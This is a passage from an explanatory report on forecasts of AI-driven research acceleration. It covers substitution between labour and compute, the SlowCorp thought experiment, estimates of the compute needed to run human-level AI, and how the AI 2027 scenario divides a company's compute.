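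They also disagreed about whether the speed-up would last. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to come ten times as fast, but ten years' worth only about three times as fast. Researcher 5 expected the opposite, with ten years' worth taking one or two years. Progress could slow down as the readily available improvements run out and new ones need more compute, or speed up if abundant labour finds a new paradigm as important as the transformer.

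Most of these estimates are far below what Greenblatt's formula gives. With 900 times the labour, it makes research 59 times as fast, or about 32 times if we apply his allowance for crowding to the 30 copies. A formula that treats compute as harder to replace fits the interviews better. If we keep his weights but set σ, the elasticity of substitution, between 0.5 and 0.83, research is 2.5 to 19 times as fast, a range that includes most of the interview estimates.

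The interviews still aren't good evidence for such a σ. Researchers know from their work how long experiments wait in the queue and how often a bug ruins a result, but none of them has worked at a company with 900 times the usual labour, where people might plan experiments quite differently. Forethought found the five interviewees through professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The interviews also predate the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI now use in their research.

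METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on a similar question with 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people chosen for their record of accurate predictions. They ran it because better measurements of what AI can do in research had not settled how much acceleration to expect, and people who accept the same test results still disagree about this.

### The slow corporation

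Most people find it easier to imagine a company with worse staff than one with superhuman staff. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, use this to test people's intuitions about the second case. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total compute:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
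| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Best staff | No better than today's median | As today | All world-class |
| Compute | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. SlowCorp is roughly the reverse, with far less research labour than NormalCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of a year to match what SlowCorp achieves in a year. If losing that much labour slows research tenfold, he argues, gaining a similar amount should speed it up at least about tenfold, and his best guess is 20-fold. Someone who thinks SlowCorp would be crippled but AutomatedCorp would barely speed up needs to explain the difference.

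One possible explanation is that companies already hire people and buy chips in sensible proportions. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat. With a hundredth of the water, a farmer harvests far less, but a hundred times the water hardly helps. The CES formula from the economic estimates gives the same pattern when σ is low. With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, a tenth of the labour makes research 5.5 times slower, while ten times the labour makes it only 1.8 times as fast. So the argument is largely circular unless there is separate evidence that today's proportions of people and chips are not special.

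Greenblatt thinks the history of the field is evidence that the two inputs can work well together in a wide range of proportions. Research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, and researchers have kept finding good uses for it. If the range were narrow, extra compute should have stopped helping long ago.

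A critic replied that the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, whose number has not grown. The critic said that if nobody had been allowed to run anything bigger than AlexNet, extra compute might well have stopped helping, because there wouldn't have been enough people to plan all the small experiments. Greenblatt doubted this, arguing that people could have run huge numbers of small experiments by having a program vary the settings or evolve the designs. The critic conceded that automated searches make a difference but pointed out that they replace thinking with compute. AutomatedCorp would have to replace compute with thinking, and it's unclear what method would do that.

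The critic has the stronger argument, because Greenblatt's example supports substitution in only one direction. AutomatedCorp could still catch bugs, stop bad runs early and learn more from each result, as the interviewees suggested. How much that would help depends again on how small an experiment can be and still be informative. Another participant guessed that companies usually test a new training method with at least 1% of the final run's compute before they adopt it. Greenblatt replied that if only experiments near the frontier mattered, everything learned at smaller scales would be useless for powerful AI, yet people still use transformers and mixtures of experts.

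SlowCorp also has handicaps unrelated to labour. To use its compute within a week, it would need about 500 million H100s at once, and it couldn't make a long training run finish in time just by adding chips. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore such difficulties, but it is hard to stop them from influencing an intuitive judgement. SlowCorp's staff would also be using methods designed for companies that have a year, whereas a world that had always worked at SlowCorp's pace would have developed methods better suited to it. Both points suggest that estimating AutomatedCorp's advantage from SlowCorp's slowness would overstate it.

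### Forecasts of running compute

In January 2023, the median forecast on Metaculus was that running an AI on a par with a human would take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That is the computing power of about 300 H100s, or 3,600 of the gaming cards in Byrnes's estimate. It is 3,000 times his upper bound.

Greenblatt and Lifland's estimate is close to Byrnes's. In their scenario, an AI that matches the best human researchers needs only a fifth of an H100, or about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, to think at human speed. They assume the company has already had time to make its algorithms more efficient, so a forecaster considering an earlier, less efficient system would reasonably give a higher figure.

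Even at the Metaculus figure, OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 would be enough to run about 5,800 copies of the system, but a gaming PC could not run one.

Greenblatt expects the computing power needed for training to differ from the human figure by much more than the computing power needed for running does. He assumes that training his AI researchers takes about 10²⁸ FLOP, compared with 10²³ to 10²⁴ for a human lifetime. Running one of them for a year would take about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so training takes as much computation as about 1.6 million years of running. That ratio is between the 20 for a human engineer and Karnofsky's several hundred million.

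### How AI 2027 divides the compute

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which a leading company automates AI research during 2027. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, works out how that company would use its chips.

| Share of the company's compute | 2024 | 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
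| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving outside users | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Dean forecasts that by the end of 2027 the company will use 6% of its compute to run about 600,000 AI researchers, each producing 430 tokens a second. He doesn't expect it to run more, because it would then have plenty of research labour but too little compute for experiments. He calls experiment compute "an increasingly important bottleneck" and expects the company to use almost six times as much compute for experiments as for running the researchers.

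Suppose the 20% for training goes to one large run, and a useful experiment takes a hundredth as much compute. The company could then do about 175 such experiments in the time the run takes, or one for every 3,400 AI researchers. Most researchers would have to work on much smaller experiments, or on something that needs hardly any compute.

If the forecast is right, Dean's split also means that Greenblatt's formula can't hold for very large amounts of labour. A company that followed the formula would give researchers 60% of the compute it divides between them and experiments, assuming that extra copies add up without crowding. Dean gives them 15%. Greenblatt and Lifland themselves assume that AutomatedCorp uses a fifth of all its compute to run its researchers. In both scenarios a unit of labour comes to need very little compute, yet the company doesn't shift most of its compute towards labour,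 which suggests a σ below 1.

Dean labels this part of his forecast a best guess, and it can be partly checked against company accounts. His share for outside users in 2026 looks good, since Anthropic's was between 27% and 34% in the first half of that year. His figure for experiments in 2024 looks too low, since research made up about 17% of compute spending in OpenAI's own documents for that year, even before Epoch's upward adjustment. Companies draw the line between training and research differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, experiments were probably using a large share of compute well before AI did much of the research, and the jump from 4% to 35% is partly due to the low starting point.

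### From compute to dates

Forecasters who use explicit models reach very different dates depending on what they treat as scarce. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of the AI Impacts surveys, list several models' median years for the arrival of human-level or transformative AI. Cotra's anchors, based on training compute, give 2052. A model of when people could emulate a whole brain gives 2064, and one based on the insights researchers still need gives a date after 3000. Forecasts based on overall judgement are mostly earlier and have changed quickly. The Metaculus median, for example, went from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

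Greenblatt expects progress to start slowing by around 2030 if very impressive AI hasn't arrived by then, because investment and chip factories can't expand fast enough to sustain the recent growth in compute. He thinks better algorithms would then account for a somewhat larger share of progress but would also come more slowly, because growing compute is a large part of what produces them.

Superforecasters have been more sceptical that having enough compute determines when transformative AI arrives. In a 2022 tournament, they forecast several of the inputs to Cotra's model, such as hardware costs. With their forecasts as inputs, her model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100. When asked directly, they expected it later than that.
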